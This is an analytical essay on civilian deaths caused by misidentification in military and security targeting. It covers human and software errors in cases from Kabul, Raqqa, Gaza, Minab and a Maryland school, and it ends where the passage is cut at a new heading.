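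*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026) describes a 2019 US attack in Syria on a vehicle carrying three farm workers. The men were driving home from an olive press through Barisha, about 300 metres from where US special forces were raiding the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State. Most American surveillance was focused on the compound. Human observers missed the vehicle, but the Pentagon's Maven software detected it, and the ground commander called in an attack. Two of the men died, and the third, Barakat, lost an arm.

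This was an ordinary civilian vehicle, but the error had the same form. Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and a person decided that it was hostile. Without the software, the men might have passed unnoticed. Its better detection led a person to judge who they were, but could not help that person judge correctly. The US military rejected Barakat's claim of harm and has never released the results of a second review.

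### The school at Minab

A vehicle can change hands in an afternoon, but buildings usually change use more slowly. This gives an army more time to notice the change, but also more time for its records to go out of date.

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, missiles struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, including 123 children aged 13 or younger. Teachers had just told pupils school was closing because of the war, and many parents had not yet arrived to collect them. A surviving teacher said a second missile hit the building less than a minute after the first.

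The school stood fewer than 100 yards from a naval base of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, part of Iran's military, and had once been inside the base's perimeter. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images in which a wall separating the two first appears between 2013 and 2016. An outdoor play area is visible on Google Earth as early as 2017, according to a March report in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). A label marking the building as part of the base would have been reasonable before the wall went up, but about a decade out of date by the day of the attack.

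Within two weeks of the Minab school strike, the press reported that a preliminary US military inquiry had found the United States responsible and blamed outdated targeting data (Human Rights Watch, *Iran*, 2026). According to Völkerrechtsblog's *Lessons Learned from the Minab School Strike* (2026), US Central Command reportedly took the coordinates from Defense Intelligence Agency data that still listed the school as a military site. Intelligence officers are supposed to check old data against material from the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency, which supplies satellite imagery, but it seems that nobody checked this entry properly.

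Two later accounts help to explain why. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarises a Los Angeles Times report that an analyst had noticed changes at the site years earlier, but others missed the analyst's note because the military's computer systems were not connected. CNN's sources, cited in The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*, said the Pentagon's target-development platform contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, and personnel ignored repeated warnings for the sake of "expediency", which is harder to excuse. Both accounts could be true. An alert about the age of an entry depends only on its date, so it could have appeared even though the note about the school was in another system.

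If CNN's sources are right, the alerts also matter legally. The presumption that a school is in civilian use applies only in cases of doubt. An entry that lists the building without qualification as part of a base removes that doubt, but a warning that the entry is old should restore it. Checking would not have been difficult. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* mentions a Reuters finding that even Iranian business listings included the school.

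In September 2026 a UN fact-finding mission reached a much harsher conclusion than the preliminary inquiry. It found reasonable grounds to believe that US forces had carried out an indiscriminate attack amounting to a war crime, according to Geo News' *UN mission finds grounds to believe US committed war crimes in Iran* (2026). The mission called the school clearly identifiable and found no evidence of military use. It concluded that the failure to update the database and confirm the target went beyond negligence, and that the United States knew there was a substantial risk of hitting a civilian object and acted recklessly.

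The mission also ruled out a stray missile. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that the mission found the school building was the intended point of impact and the damage was not a side effect of an attack on the base. The strike was therefore a misidentification in the strict sense. The report is not legally binding, and "reasonable grounds" is a lower standard than a criminal conviction requires. The White House and the State Department rejected the report. President Trump had said in June that nobody attacked the school on purpose, which is compatible with the mission's finding of recklessness.

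Fewer people were available to catch such errors than a few years earlier. In an October 2026 letter published by the Office of Representative Crow (2026), members of Congress wrote that Central Command's staff for preventing civilian harm had reportedly shrunk from more than ten people to one full-time employee. The Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence had shrunk from over thirty people to seven. The programme was partly meant to identify where schools and other civilian buildings were.

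The US military used AI in the campaign, but the role it played is still disputed. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) reports that, according to senior officials, the Maven Smart System, the current version of the Pentagon's platform, helped identify top-priority targets and choose weapons. Accounts differ over Claude, Anthropic's language model, which worked with Maven. The Decoder cites reports that Claude suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, whereas The New York Times (2026) wrote that it helps identify points of interest but does not directly create targets.

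There is little sign that software misidentified the school as a base in an image. The building was already on file, and Semafor's sources blamed people. Semafor also reported that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and much less for fixed sites it has already identified. That early account, published less than three weeks after the strike, leaves other possibilities open. Maven may have ranked an old entry highly without anyone checking its age. AI may also have contributed by speeding up targeting. US forces reportedly struck nearly 2,000 targets in four days, which leaves little time to re-examine each one.

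Legal scholars disagree about how much this matters. Crootof (2026), in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes*, blames a deeply flawed process for choosing targets, whether or not AI was part of it. Natali Gbele's argument in Völkerrechtsblog implies that the process and the software are harder to separate. Software can spread an outdated entry quickly through the system, and people tend to trust what it shows them, so Gbele argues the duty to verify a target should extend to the software that helped select it. On the public evidence, Crootof has the stronger case about Minab, because an outdated entry and a skipped check are enough to explain the strike. Gbele's argument is stronger for future campaigns in which software supplies more of the targets.

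The Pentagon's findings could settle part of the dispute, since its investigators examined whether AI models or other software were to blame. A US official told the Associated Press that the military had evidence almost immediately that the site of the school had been hit; The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) published the AP's reconstruction in July. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* cites a CNN report that the military then delayed a related intelligence review. In mid-October the Pentagon was planning to withhold its report until after the November midterm elections, according to Common Dreams' *Pentagon Plans to Withhold Report on US Massacre of Iranian Kids* (2026).

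## Civilian objects mistaken for weapons

A tractor is several metres long, so a person can usually recognise it in drone footage. A rifle, a spade, a folded tripod and a length of pipe are each about a metre long and a few centimetres thick. From the air, they can all look like the same faint line beside a person, so an analyst or a recognition system has to use the surroundings to tell them apart.

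### How many pixels a rifle covers

Suppose a drone hovers at 1,000 metres with its camera pointing straight down. The camera records 1,920 pixels across, and its lens takes in an angle of 20 degrees. The strip of ground in the picture is this wide:

width = 2 × height × tan(angle/2) = 2 × 1,000 × tan(10°) ≈ 353 metres

An image 1,920 pixels across that covers 353 metres of ground has a resolution of about 18 centimetres per pixel. At that resolution, a metre-long object lying flat spans five or six pixels. A person seen from above, about half a metre across the shoulders, spans about three.

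Thickness matters too, because each pixel records the average brightness of its patch of ground. A rifle 5 centimetres thick fills about 28% of an 18-centimetre patch. If the rifle has a brightness of 20 and the dirt road beneath it 100, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), the pixel has a brightness of about 78. A wheel rut or a shadow could darken the road just as much.

The object often covers fewer pixels than this. If someone holds the rifle upright, a camera directly overhead captures little more than its end. A camera looking down at 45 degrees from the same height is about 1,400 metres from its subject, which cuts a metre-long object to four pixels at most. Many detectors also shrink each frame before analysing it, often to 640 pixels across, which would reduce the original five or six pixels to fewer than two. An analyst watching the full-size video may therefore have more detail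 to work with than the software.

Zooming in helps. With a 2-degree lens at 1,000 metres, a metre-long object covers about 55 pixels, which is probably enough to tell a spade from a rifle in good light. But the picture is only 35 metres wide, so the operator can't watch the rest of the street. At 5,000 metres, the same object covers 11 pixels through the same lens.

A sensor may record a gardener's spade only as a thin dark line, and more training images cannot restore the missing shape. If most of the people with such lines beside them in a recogniser's training images were soldiers, the recogniser may well label the spade "rifle". People fill in missing detail in much the same way, based on what they expect to find.

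### A child, a building and some white bags

People, not software, did the recognising in the best-documented wartime cases.

On 12 November 2015, American forces in Ramadi, Iraq, watched a man drag an "unknown heavy object" into what they took to be an Islamic State fighting position, and struck the building. The object was a child, who died in the strike. *Hidden Pentagon Records Reveal Patterns of Failure in Deadly Airstrikes* (Khan, 2021) describes the case using confidential military assessments that The New York Times obtained. According to Airwars (2023), reviewers could see that the object was a person when they watched the video on a 62-inch high-definition television.

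The bigger screen may not be the only reason the reviewers spotted a second person. They were checking for civilian casualties, whereas the people who watched before the strike were looking for fighters. Either way, the video contained enough detail to recognise that person, and nobody did so in time.

The viewers did not mistake the child for a weapon. They accurately called the object unknown but attacked anyway, apparently because they had already judged the man and the building to be hostile. A recogniser with an "unknown" class would not have protected the child either if its users had reasoned the same way. In its public statement in April 2016, which Airwars reproduces, the US military mentioned only that a strike on fighters had killed one civilian and left out the misidentification.

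Watching for longer does not always prevent misidentification. On 7 December 2016, coalition forces struck a building in Raqqa, Syria, after observing it for six hours. They believed that the people there were carrying weapons and wearing tactical vests, which soldiers use to hold ammunition. They were wrong on both counts, and the strike killed at least seven civilians. Longer observation can correct a passing error, such as a shadow that looks like a gun for a few seconds, but not one caused by low resolution, because every frame is equally coarse. In other cases that Airwars reviewed, better imagery showed that the supposed weapons had never existed, but the military examined it only after someone had alleged civilian deaths.

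Even a sharp picture may not show what is inside a container. On 20 November 2016, a US special operations task force was investigating a report of an Islamic State explosives factory in a village north of Raqqa. Its operators saw white bags in a walled compound and judged that they held ammonium nitrate, a fertiliser that is also used to make bombs. They followed two trucks from the compound and struck one of them. The strike seemed to set off secondary explosions, which can mean that a target contained explosives. The operators then received approval to strike three buildings, based on the bags and the apparent secondary explosions.

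Khan reports that the military's own review contradicted almost all of this. Analysts found no ammonium nitrate, and the supposed secondary explosions were reflections from a nearby building. Images covering six months suggested that the compound was a cotton gin, where workers separate cotton fibre from seeds. The review concluded that two civilians had died, while online reports had put the number at nine. The task force still called the gin a legitimate target, citing a news report that Islamic State controlled three-quarters of Syria's cotton production.

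A bag of cotton and a bag of fertiliser can look identical at any resolution, and so can containers of water and of explosives, which US forces confused in Kabul in 2021. The operators near Raqqa interpreted both the bags and the explosions using the same intelligence report, so the explosions did much less to confirm their reading of the bags than they seemed to. The best evidence against that reading came from the site's history, which a recogniser working on a single image or a few minutes of video would not have.

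### Rockets that were too short

At about 6 p.m. on 29 December 2008, an Israeli drone fired a missile at a flatbed truck outside a metal workshop in Jabalya, Gaza. Israel released video of men loading cylinders onto the truck and said it had struck a vehicle carrying dozens of Grad-type rockets. The cylinders were oxygen tanks for welding. The family that owned the workshop said they were moving the tanks because an Israeli strike next door had destroyed the workshop's rear wall and they feared looters.

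According to Human Rights Watch's *Precisely Wrong* (2009), the family's tanks were 1.62 metres long and a Grad rocket is 2.87 metres long. At 18 centimetres of ground per pixel, a tank would be about nine pixels long and a rocket about 16, although both would be only about a pixel wide. An analyst could tell them apart by length even if the picture was too coarse to show their shape. The truck also gave a sense of scale. The men were laying the tanks across the truck bed, which was narrower than a Grad rocket is long, so rockets would have stuck out over the sides. The drone filmed the parked truck for more than two minutes.

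In April 2009 Israel conceded that the cylinders were oxygen tanks. *The Operation in Gaza*, a longer Israeli account, maintains that they "looked like Grad rockets based on their size and shape", but attributes the error to how close the truck was to sites that Hamas used for launching rockets. If that is right, the people watching relied more on the truck's location than on the image. Human Rights Watch's measurements also support this, though its researchers measured tanks that the family picked out for them weeks later.

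It was reasonable to suspect rockets in that part of Gaza, and Israel considered it urgent to destroy them before they reached a launch site. But the suspicion was easy to test, because the length of the oxygen tanks could have disproved it. Software could apply the same test by measuring an object against a vehicle of known size. This would distinguish oxygen tanks from Grad rockets, but not a spade from a rifle of the same length.

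Israel counted four Hamas operatives and four civilians among the dead, while Human Rights Watch counted nine civilians, two of them aged 13. Human Rights Watch found none of their names on a list of 171 dead fighters published by Hamas, although it notes that the list may be incomplete. Israel also said that Hamas would probably have used the tanks to make rockets, but Human Rights Watch points out that a possible future use would not have made them a lawful target.

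*The Operation in Gaza* compares the strike to a NATO attack near Djakovica, Kosovo, in April 1999, when pilots mistook refugees on tractors for a military convoy and killed about 75 people. RFE/RL (1999) reported that the pilot NATO held responsible was convinced the vehicles belonged to Serb forces who were burning villages. NATO claimed that military vehicles had been hiding in the convoy, but none of the survivors interviewed for the Los Angeles Times' *Searching for Answers in a Tragedy* confirmed this.

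A tractor is far larger than a rifle, but from high enough up it is just as hard to recognise. With the 20-degree lens, a four-metre tractor covers about 22 pixels from 1,000 metres and only about four from 5,000. A committee advising the prosecutor of the ICTY, the UN war crimes tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, accepted that pilots flying high at several hundred miles an hour would struggle to tell civilian vehicles from military ones. Most of the aircraft were single-seat F-16s, whose pilots had to fly and identify the target alone. The committee thought the crews could have benefited from flying lower for a closer look early on. But the crews had stopped attacking when they suspected civilians were present, and the committee recommended against a criminal investigation.

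Israel's comparison is weak because the conditions were different. The F-16 pilots were trying to identify vehicles from fast jets. The drone operator in Gaza had more than two minutes to examine a parked truck, and waiting longer would have put no pilot in danger.

### A camera among real weapons

On 12 July 2007, two US Apache helicopters were supporting troops under fire in Baghdad when their crews spotted a group of men. One of them, Reuters photographer Namir Noor-Eldeen, leaned around a wall to photograph an American Humvee about 100 metres away. The crew mistook his camera lens for a rocket-propelled grenade launcher, according to *CENTCOM Releases Report on Apache Gun Camera Video From Iraq* (2010), an article on Military.com. The helicopters opened fire and killed about a dozen people, including Noor-Eldeen and a Reuters colleague.

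A photographer and a soldier with an RPG may both stay behind cover, lean out and point a tube at a vehicle, so posture can be misleading, though it is often a useful clue to what a person is holding. The US Army's *Investigation into Civilian Casualties Resulting from an Engagement on 12 July 2007* (2010) includes stills from a helicopter's gun camera that show a photographer doing this. The investigators had photographs of a Canon camera from the scene and the pictures of the Humvee from its memory card, but they labelled the object in the stills only a "probable telephoto lens".

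Other people in the group did have weapons. The investigators labelled a rifle and an RPG in a still from about half a minute earlier, and soldiers who reached the scene photographed an AK-47 and an RPG launcher. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Killings of Iraqi journalists*, the inquiry found that the crews had followed the laws of war and had identified armed men "with reasonable certainty" within 300 feet of where US forces were under attack.

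Because there were real weapons in the group, the crews might have fired even if they had not mistaken the camera for an RPG. But a man aiming an RPG at a Humvee is a much more urgent threat than a man standing in the street with a rifle, so the mistake could have cut short any further checks. A recognition system with no category for cameras could also have mistaken the lens for an RPG.

The US Army investigators recommended that journalists wear identifying vests and that someone notify coalition forces when journalists are working nearby. An aircrew can see a vest only if it covers enough pixels in the image, but a notification that reaches the crew could work even when the image is poor.

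### Civilians who really are armed

Where many civilians own guns, carrying one is weak evidence that someone is a fighter, so even a perfect rifle detector would have been of limited use in Baghdad in 2007. The Military.com article notes that security guards, Iraqi police out of uniform and ordinary residents all carried AK rifles. Its writer doubted that helicopter crews were allowed to shoot people merely for carrying a weapon, exaggerating that otherwise "half that city would have been mowed down".

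Simply carrying a gun also fails the ICRC's harm test, so a civilian does not lose legal protection by doing it. A recognition system could correctly label a soldier, a hunter or a villager guarding a house against looters as an "armed person", but only the soldier is a lawful target on those facts alone.

A developer could split the rifle class into hunting and military rifles, but the two would still look the same at five or six pixels. With a closer view, the software might tell them apart, but a villager may own an old army rifle, and a fighter short of equipment may use a hunting gun. The type of gun would therefore be only weak evidence of whether the person holding it was a fighter.

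Small attack drones give civilians near the front another reason to carry a gun, because a shotgun can bring down a drone at close range. A civilian driver on a supply road might fire at a drone that is diving towards the car. The drone's attack is unlawful, and the ICRC's guidance does not count necessary and proportionate self-defence against such an attack as direct participation in hostilities. Shooting down a passing reconnaissance drone to help the local army probably would count.

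In both cases the drone's camera would show a person pointing a gun at it. Software that treated this as proof of hostile intent would be most likely to misclassify civilians as attackers when they were defending themselves. The gun would also be hard to recognise, because a barrel pointing straight at the camera appears as little more than a dot. An umbrella or a pole raised towards the drone could look much the same.

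Correctly identifying one armed man can still mislead an attacker about the people around him. On 13 January 2017, the crew of a US drone over Mosul, Iraq, saw a man on a rooftop with a rifle beside him, then saw him firing. American forces judged that Islamic State was using a building there and struck it. The crew may well have been right about the rifle, but it did not show who was inside the building. Three families were sheltering there, and eight civilians died. The military also counted eight enemy dead, although a survivor, Qusay Saad, told Khan that he never saw any fighters.

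Khan reports that under the American rules in that campaign, the officer approving a strike needed "reasonable certainty" that the target performed a function for the enemy. Carrying a weapon was not enough by itself, though a rifle can be part of the evidence, along with where a person is and whom they are shooting at. If a recogniser outputs only "armed person", someone else has to judge the rest.

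### A crisp packet in Baltimore County

Schools use software that looks for guns in security camera footage, and an error by the software can pass through several people, as happened in Baltimore County, Maryland, on 20 October 2025. A student named Taki Allen was eating Doritos with friends outside Kenwood High School and put the empty packet in his pocket. Minutes later, he told The Baltimore Banner, police officers pulled up, pointed their guns at him and handcuffed him. The school's gun-detection system, Omnilert, had flagged the packet as a possible firearm.

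School safety staff quickly determined that the software had made a mistake and there was no weapon, as Tsui and Sottile report in *Student handcuffed after Doritos bag mistaken for a gun*. According to AFRO (2025), the school system's alert was called off, but the principal contacted a school resource officer, who called the police. Armed officers still responded. In a joint statement with the police, Baltimore County Public Schools (2025) promised further steps to improve staff's understanding, and officials told The Baltimore Banner that staff needed retraining.

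Handheld objects are usually easier to recognise in images from a school camera than in images from a drone. On a camera with the same 1,920 pixels and a 90-degree lens, each pixel covers about one centimetre at a distance of 10 metres. A packet or a pistol 20 centimetres long therefore covers about 19 pixels, more than three times as many as the rifle seen from 1,000 metres. The camera is also fixed, so developers can test it against the same background every day. Software still mistook a packet for a gun under such conditions, which suggests that extra pixels alone will not prevent these errors. However, one incident is not enough to estimate an error rate, and a system trained on aerial images could make different mistakes.

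Guns are so rare in schools that even a good detector may produce mostly false alarms. Near a front line, many of the guns it detects will be real, and the harder task is working out who is holding them. The police in Baltimore County could search Allen and find the packet, but a drone crew cannot search someone on the ground, so it must either keep watching or decide from what the camera shows.

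## Ordinary behaviour read as hostile activity

A drone crew that watches people for long enough can see what they do as well as what they carry. Military analysts use the term "pattern of life" for inferring who someone is from their movements and habits over time. This can protect civilians, for example by showing that a man with a long, thin tool walks to the same field every morning. But American analysts in Iraq, Syria and Afghanistan have also mistaken a drive home, or a night in a shelter, for preparations to attack.

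### From tracks to a judgment

Tracking software turns a car's journey into a list of positions and times, from which software or an analyst can pick out events. A stop appears as a run of nearly identical positions, and a group as several tracks that stay close together. Loading and digging are harder to detect because this requires recognising people's movements and objects that may cover only a few pixels. The software or the analyst then compares these events with what attackers did before past attacks. A man digging at a roadside might be burying a bomb or clearing an irrigation ditch.

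How much a match should raise suspicion depends on how often attackers and other people behave that way. Dividing the attackers' rate by everyone else's gives the likelihood ratio, the number by which an observation multiplies the odds that someone is an attacker. Suppose 80% of drivers carrying bombs load their cars carefully, and so do 60% of other drivers. The ratio is 80/60, or about 1.3, so careful loading raises the odds by only a third. Four independent clues of this strength would multiply the odds by about 3.2.

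An analyst who believes that only 10% of ordinary drivers load their cars carefully will use a ratio of 8 instead. Four such clues would multiply the odds by 8 × 8 × 8 × 8, or 4,096. This analyst has seen the same things but knows less about ordinary drivers, and studying past attacks will not supply that knowledge.

Speed is a weak clue that a vehicle is hostile. Fighters drive fast to avoid aircraft, but so does almost anyone else crossing a war zone. On 11 May 2017, American-led forces fighting Islamic State struck a vehicle because of how fast it was going, according to declassified documents that Airwars reviewed. The strike killed two people, and officials who checked the video afterwards quickly identified them as children.

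Analysts have misread groups too. In July 2016 a US special operations task force watched what it took to be a large number of fighters travelling in pickups to three "staging areas" at Tokhar, a hamlet in northern Syria. It concluded that they were assembling for a counterattack and bombed the sites shortly before 3 a.m. According to survivors cited by Khan, about 200 villagers had walked to four houses on the edge of the hamlet every night for a month to get as far as possible from the fighting. The New York Times documented more than 120 dead villagers, while the military estimated that seven to 24 civilians might have died among the fighters.

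The villagers had seen drones overhead for weeks and assumed the coalition knew they were there. Anyone who had watched their nightly walk for that long would have had good reason to doubt that a counterattack was forming. In other cases in the same files, American forces mistook men riding motorcycles "in formation" for attackers, and rescuers rushing to a bombed building for fighters.

Farmers have also been misidentified, though it is not always clear that their work was the reason. On 3 May 2023 the US military announced that it had targeted a senior al-Qaeda leader in Syria. Rescuers said the dead man was Lutfi Hassan Masto, a 60-year-old farmer, and that his sheep had died with him. Airwars compares the case with strikes that relied on behaviour. But it is unclear from the accounts published that spring what drew attention to Masto, so the case is weak evidence that analysts misread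 farm work.

### Eight hours in Kabul

Zemari Ahmadi, an electrical engineer, worked for an American aid group in Kabul. On 29 August 2021, in the last days of the US withdrawal from Afghanistan, American drones followed his car for eight hours before one of them fired a missile at it. According to the official accounts, people made the judgments, using drone video and intelligence reports.

Three days before the US drone strike in Kabul, a bomber had killed 13 US service members and at least 170 Afghans at the city's airport. General Kenneth McKenzie, the commander of U.S. Central Command, said in a briefing (U.S. Central Command, 2021) that American forces received more than 60 pieces of intelligence about imminent threats in the 36 hours before the strike. One recurring detail was that Islamic State's Afghan branch would use a white Toyota Corolla. Up to six drones watched a compound that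 the military linked to the group, and when a white Corolla stopped there, they followed it. The car was a weak clue, because The Intercept's *No Accountability in Military Probe of Kabul Drone Strike* (2021) notes that the white Corolla is considered the most common vehicle on Afghan roads.

McKenzie's timeline can be set beside what New York Times reporters later learned from Ahmadi's colleagues and family.

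| Local time | What the drones showed | What Ahmadi was doing |
|---|---|---|
| 8:52 a.m. | The car stops at the watched compound, where a man hands over a bag | Collecting a laptop from his boss's home |
| 9:05 a.m. | A third man gets in with a bag | Driving a colleague to work |
| 9:35 a.m. | All three men enter a building in another compound | Arriving at the aid group's office |
| 2:00 to 3:47 p.m. | Several men load the boot | Taking water home to his family |
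| 4:11 to 4:39 p.m. | Three passengers get out at separate places | Driving colleagues home |
| 4:51 p.m. | The car backs into a walled courtyard | Arriving home |

*Military Investigation Reveals How the U.S. Botched a Drone Strike in Kabul* (Khan, 2023) describes 66 partly censored pages from the military's first inquiry, which the newspaper sued to obtain. Analysts judged that a package in the car contained explosives because of its "careful handling and size". They thought the car's "erratic route" matched Islamic State instructions for avoiding security cameras. One official told investigators that he took the house for a staging site largely because someone shut the courtyard gate right after the car entered and someone else was running in the courtyard.

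The supposed explosives were most likely water bottles, according to *Pentagon acknowledges Aug 29 drone strike in Afghanistan was a tragic mistake* (Schmitt, 2021). A 20-litre container of water weighs 20 kilograms, so people tend to lift it carefully, as they would explosives.

A coincidence had strengthened the case against Ahmadi. At about 11:20 a.m., as men were unloading bags and jugs at the office, intelligence arrived that an Islamic State cell leader was dropping off supplies somewhere in Kabul. By the time the car reached the courtyard, according to one person investigators interviewed, a new report suggested that the airport attack would not happen until the next day. That should have made the strike seem less urgent, but officials were afraid of losing the car and went ahead. The missile hit at 4:53 p.m. and killed Ahmadi, two other men and seven children.

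The strike team had reported two adults in the target area and no children. Lieutenant General Sami Said of the US Air Force, who led a second inquiry, found that a child was visible on the video two minutes before the launch. He told reporters that the child was "100% not obvious" (Stars and Stripes, 2021). Video from a CIA drone also showed children just before impact, but the pages Khan obtained do not mention this.

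The large fireball after the strike seemed to confirm that the car had carried explosives, much as the supposed secondary explosions had near Raqqa. The military later concluded that the fireball probably came from a propane tank behind the car. Analysts noticed possible civilian casualties within 20 minutes, and within three hours they judged that at least three children were dead. Three days after the strike, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff still called it "righteous".

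McKenzie said that the strike was not rushed, but also that his forces had no time to develop a pattern of life. Both statements can be true, because eight hours is a long time to follow a car but doesn't show an analyst what the driver does on other days. Ahmadi's colleagues told reporters that he regularly came in to fill large water canisters, according to GIJN's *How the NYT's Pulitzer-Winning Series Exposed Civilian Deaths in the Air War*. An analyst who had watched the office for a week would probably have seen him do it before.

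### How a first guess changes the evidence

Said's findings appear in a one-page summary, the U.S. Department of Defense's *Investigation into 29 Aug CIVCAS in Afghanistan* (2021; CIVCAS means civilian casualties). The military judged the car mainly on human interpretation of intelligence and eight hours of movement. Said found no violation of the laws of war. He blamed mistakes in carrying out the strike, poor communication and confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and interpret information in ways that support an existing belief.

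In Kabul, analysts' suspicion of the car came first and shaped how they interpreted almost everything afterwards. Micah Zenko, a political scientist quoted by The Intercept, said that everyone was "primed to look for another car bomb". A winding route looked like an attempt to avoid surveillance, but a direct drive to the airport would have looked even worse, so the route was very weak evidence of whether the car was a threat.

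This also explains why analysts became so confident after eight hours of observation. Multiplying likelihood ratios works only if the clues are independent. Here, suspicion about the package made the route look more suspicious, and both made the gate look more suspicious, so analysts were partly counting the same guess several times.

According to Janes, Said defended the intelligence itself and thought the error was in deciding that it referred to "that house, and that car". The inquiry pages partly support this view, as they place the origin of the next day's rocket attack about 200 metres from the compound where the drones first picked up Ahmadi. In a dense city, intelligence can be right about a neighbourhood and still lead to the wrong house. McKenzie insisted in September that the compound was linked to Islamic State, but The New York Times found that it was the home of Ahmadi's boss.

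A similar error had killed dozens of civilians in Afghanistan in 2010. Larry Lewis, a former US government adviser on civilian protection, described the case to Schifrin and Rogin of PBS NewsHour. The details match the attack on a convoy in Uruzgan province that February. American special forces on the ground knew that enemy fighters were in a certain direction. A drone crew searched in that direction and followed three civilian vehicles, which an airstrike then hit.

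A direction without a distance is weak evidence. A direction accurate to within two degrees either way covers a strip about 700 metres wide at 10 kilometres, and anything inside the strip fits. According to Lewis, the crew settled on the nearest thing they found there. They had chosen the vehicles for being on the line, so the vehicles' position was no further evidence against them.

In West Mosul in February 2017, people went ahead with a strike even though much of what they saw suggested that the target was not a car bomb. Khan's 2021 article describes a warning about a dark, heavily armoured car bomb. An air-support coordinator scanning the video found a green vehicle whose windows seemed to be covered. He saw no sign of armour, but identified it and a white vehicle close behind as car bombs. Both were driving away from the front line. At a junction, the driver of the first vehicle got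 out and joined some people on the pavement, and the strike followed.

The driver was Majid Mahmoud Ahmed, who was fleeing with his wife and two children in a blue Opel estate car. His brother's family was in the white car. He had stopped to greet a friend. The strike killed seven people, including all four members of Ahmed's family. The missing armour, the direction of travel and the driver's stop should each have made a bomb seem less likely.

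Said called the Kabul strike "unique" among thousands because of the pressure that week, and McKenzie denied that there was a systemic problem. Lewis, who has analysed thousands of strikes, said he had seen the same patterns repeatedly and called the Kabul strike negligent. The Uruzgan and West Mosul cases support his claim of a pattern, since neither was connected to the evacuation of Kabul. It is harder to tell from the published facts whether a repeated error amounts to negligence. The Pentagon decided not to discipline anyone.

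### Patterns carried into another war

On 5 November 2023 an Israeli strike hit a car near Ainata, in southern Lebanon. It killed Samira Ayoub and her granddaughters Rimas, Taline and Liane, aged 14, 12 and 10, and wounded the girls' mother, Hoda, who was driving. The family was on its way to Beirut after heavy Israeli shelling, according to Human Rights Watch (2023). LBCI's *Tragedy in Ainata* (2023) reports that they had just stopped to buy necessities. A security camera at the shop, 1.7 kilometres from the strike, showed a woman and a child leaving the shop and at least two girls in the back of the car.

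The Israeli military said it had hit a "suspicious vehicle" carrying several terrorists and was examining the claim that civilians had been inside. It did not explain in its statement what had seemed suspicious, or whether a person or a program had picked out the car. Human Rights Watch found no evidence of a military target in the area and called for an investigation of an apparent war crime.

The girls' uncle, Samir Ayoub, who was driving ahead of them, said that before they set off he had told them to play in front of the car so that the drone overhead would see there were children. Boumzar, reporting for Reuters, could not corroborate his account. If his account is accurate, anyone who started watching once the cars were on the road would have missed the most useful evidence that children were present.

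Just Security's *A Feasible Precaution Ignored* compares this strike with the one in Kabul and states that both followed the loading of water jugs. The reports by Human Rights Watch, Reuters and LBCI mention no water, so the parallel is less certain. The article suggests that algorithms may have matched drone video of both cars to a car-bomb pattern and nominated them for attack, but acknowledges that it is "impossible to know" how either target was chosen.

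This is conjecture, and Kabul has a simpler explanation. McKenzie said his forces selected the car because of its movements at a compound they were already watching, and the inquiry pages show that people drew the later conclusions. There is too little public information to judge the Lebanon case.

According to Just Security, the US military's Maven system began as a way to counter car bombs, which have hardly featured in recent wars. A model trained on video from when car bombs were common may still flag people loading heavy containers into cars. Such alerts were sometimes right in Mosul, but they will almost always be wrong where car bombs are rare. There may also be more of them, because many more families will load containers into cars and drive away quickly if shelling cuts off the water supply or forces people to leave.

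People can carry patterns between wars too. American forces described opening gates as an "ISIS tactic" in one of the first Pentagon files Khan obtained, about a strike in northern Iraq, according to GIJN. In Kabul, an official treated the closing of a gate as evidence against Ahmadi. It is unclear whether anyone brought the idea from Iraq to Afghanistan, but houses with walled courtyards are common in both countries, and their residents open and close gates every day.

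### Training on threats

Training data can affect target-recognition software much as confirmation bias affects a person who expects an attack. A Just Security article argues that military systems learn mainly from data on combat and lawful targets, and that ordinary civilian life seems to be missing from the data or treated as background. The article does not examine any particular dataset, so this claim is plausible but not established.

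If a network is trained on thousands of clips of attackers loading cars and only a few of families doing so, it can learn how attackers behave but not how often everyone else does the same. It therefore cannot reliably estimate the likelihood ratio, which is how much more common the behaviour is among attackers than among civilians. The analyst who multiplied the odds by 4,096 had the same problem. Aid workers are especially likely to be misidentified, because they often travel in convoys and armoured vehicles, store supplies in guarded compounds and talk regularly to armed groups. A Just Security article proposes testing whether targeting software recognises protective emblems such as the red cross. That might protect a marked ambulance, but it would not help a family in an ordinary car with no emblem.

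Adding more data could worsen a system's errors if the labels come from the people who made the original mistake. For almost three weeks, the US military maintained that it had hit an Islamic State target in Kabul. If developers had added the video to a training set during that time, they would have labelled Ahmadi loading water as a man preparing a car bomb, and a network trained on it would have been more likely to flag other people carrying water jugs. There is no public evidence that this happened. Zenko notes that the military changed its account only because outside investigators looked into the strike. Most strikes get far less scrutiny, so wrong labels could remain in the data indefinitely.

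Analysts can also pass their own expectations on to the software. If they ask it to search a city's traffic for white Corollas, it will find many, however accurate it is, and each may look like a lead even though the software has only found what they asked for. If the program also counted all the white Corollas on the road that morning, analysts could at least see how little one match meant.

### The car nobody followed

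The warning about a white Corolla may have been correct. On 30 August, the day after the strike on Ahmadi, attackers fired rockets at Kabul airport, and New York Times journalists found that the launchers had been carried in a white Toyota. Said told reporters that American forces never tracked the right Corolla. McKenzie said they had watched many other people on the day of the strike, but nobody as closely as Ahmadi, because their resources were limited. Following Ahmadi therefore took up drones that might have helped to find the right car.

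Attackers can also change their habits once they know what draws attention. Islamic State's instructions to avoid cameras, which analysts treated as evidence against Ahmadi, suggest that the group was already doing so. An attacker who learned that detours and careful loading looked suspicious could load the car indoors the night before and drive straight to the target. The pattern would then mostly match people like Ahmadi, who had no reason to hide what they were doing.

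## When ordinary cars and trucks are on the target list

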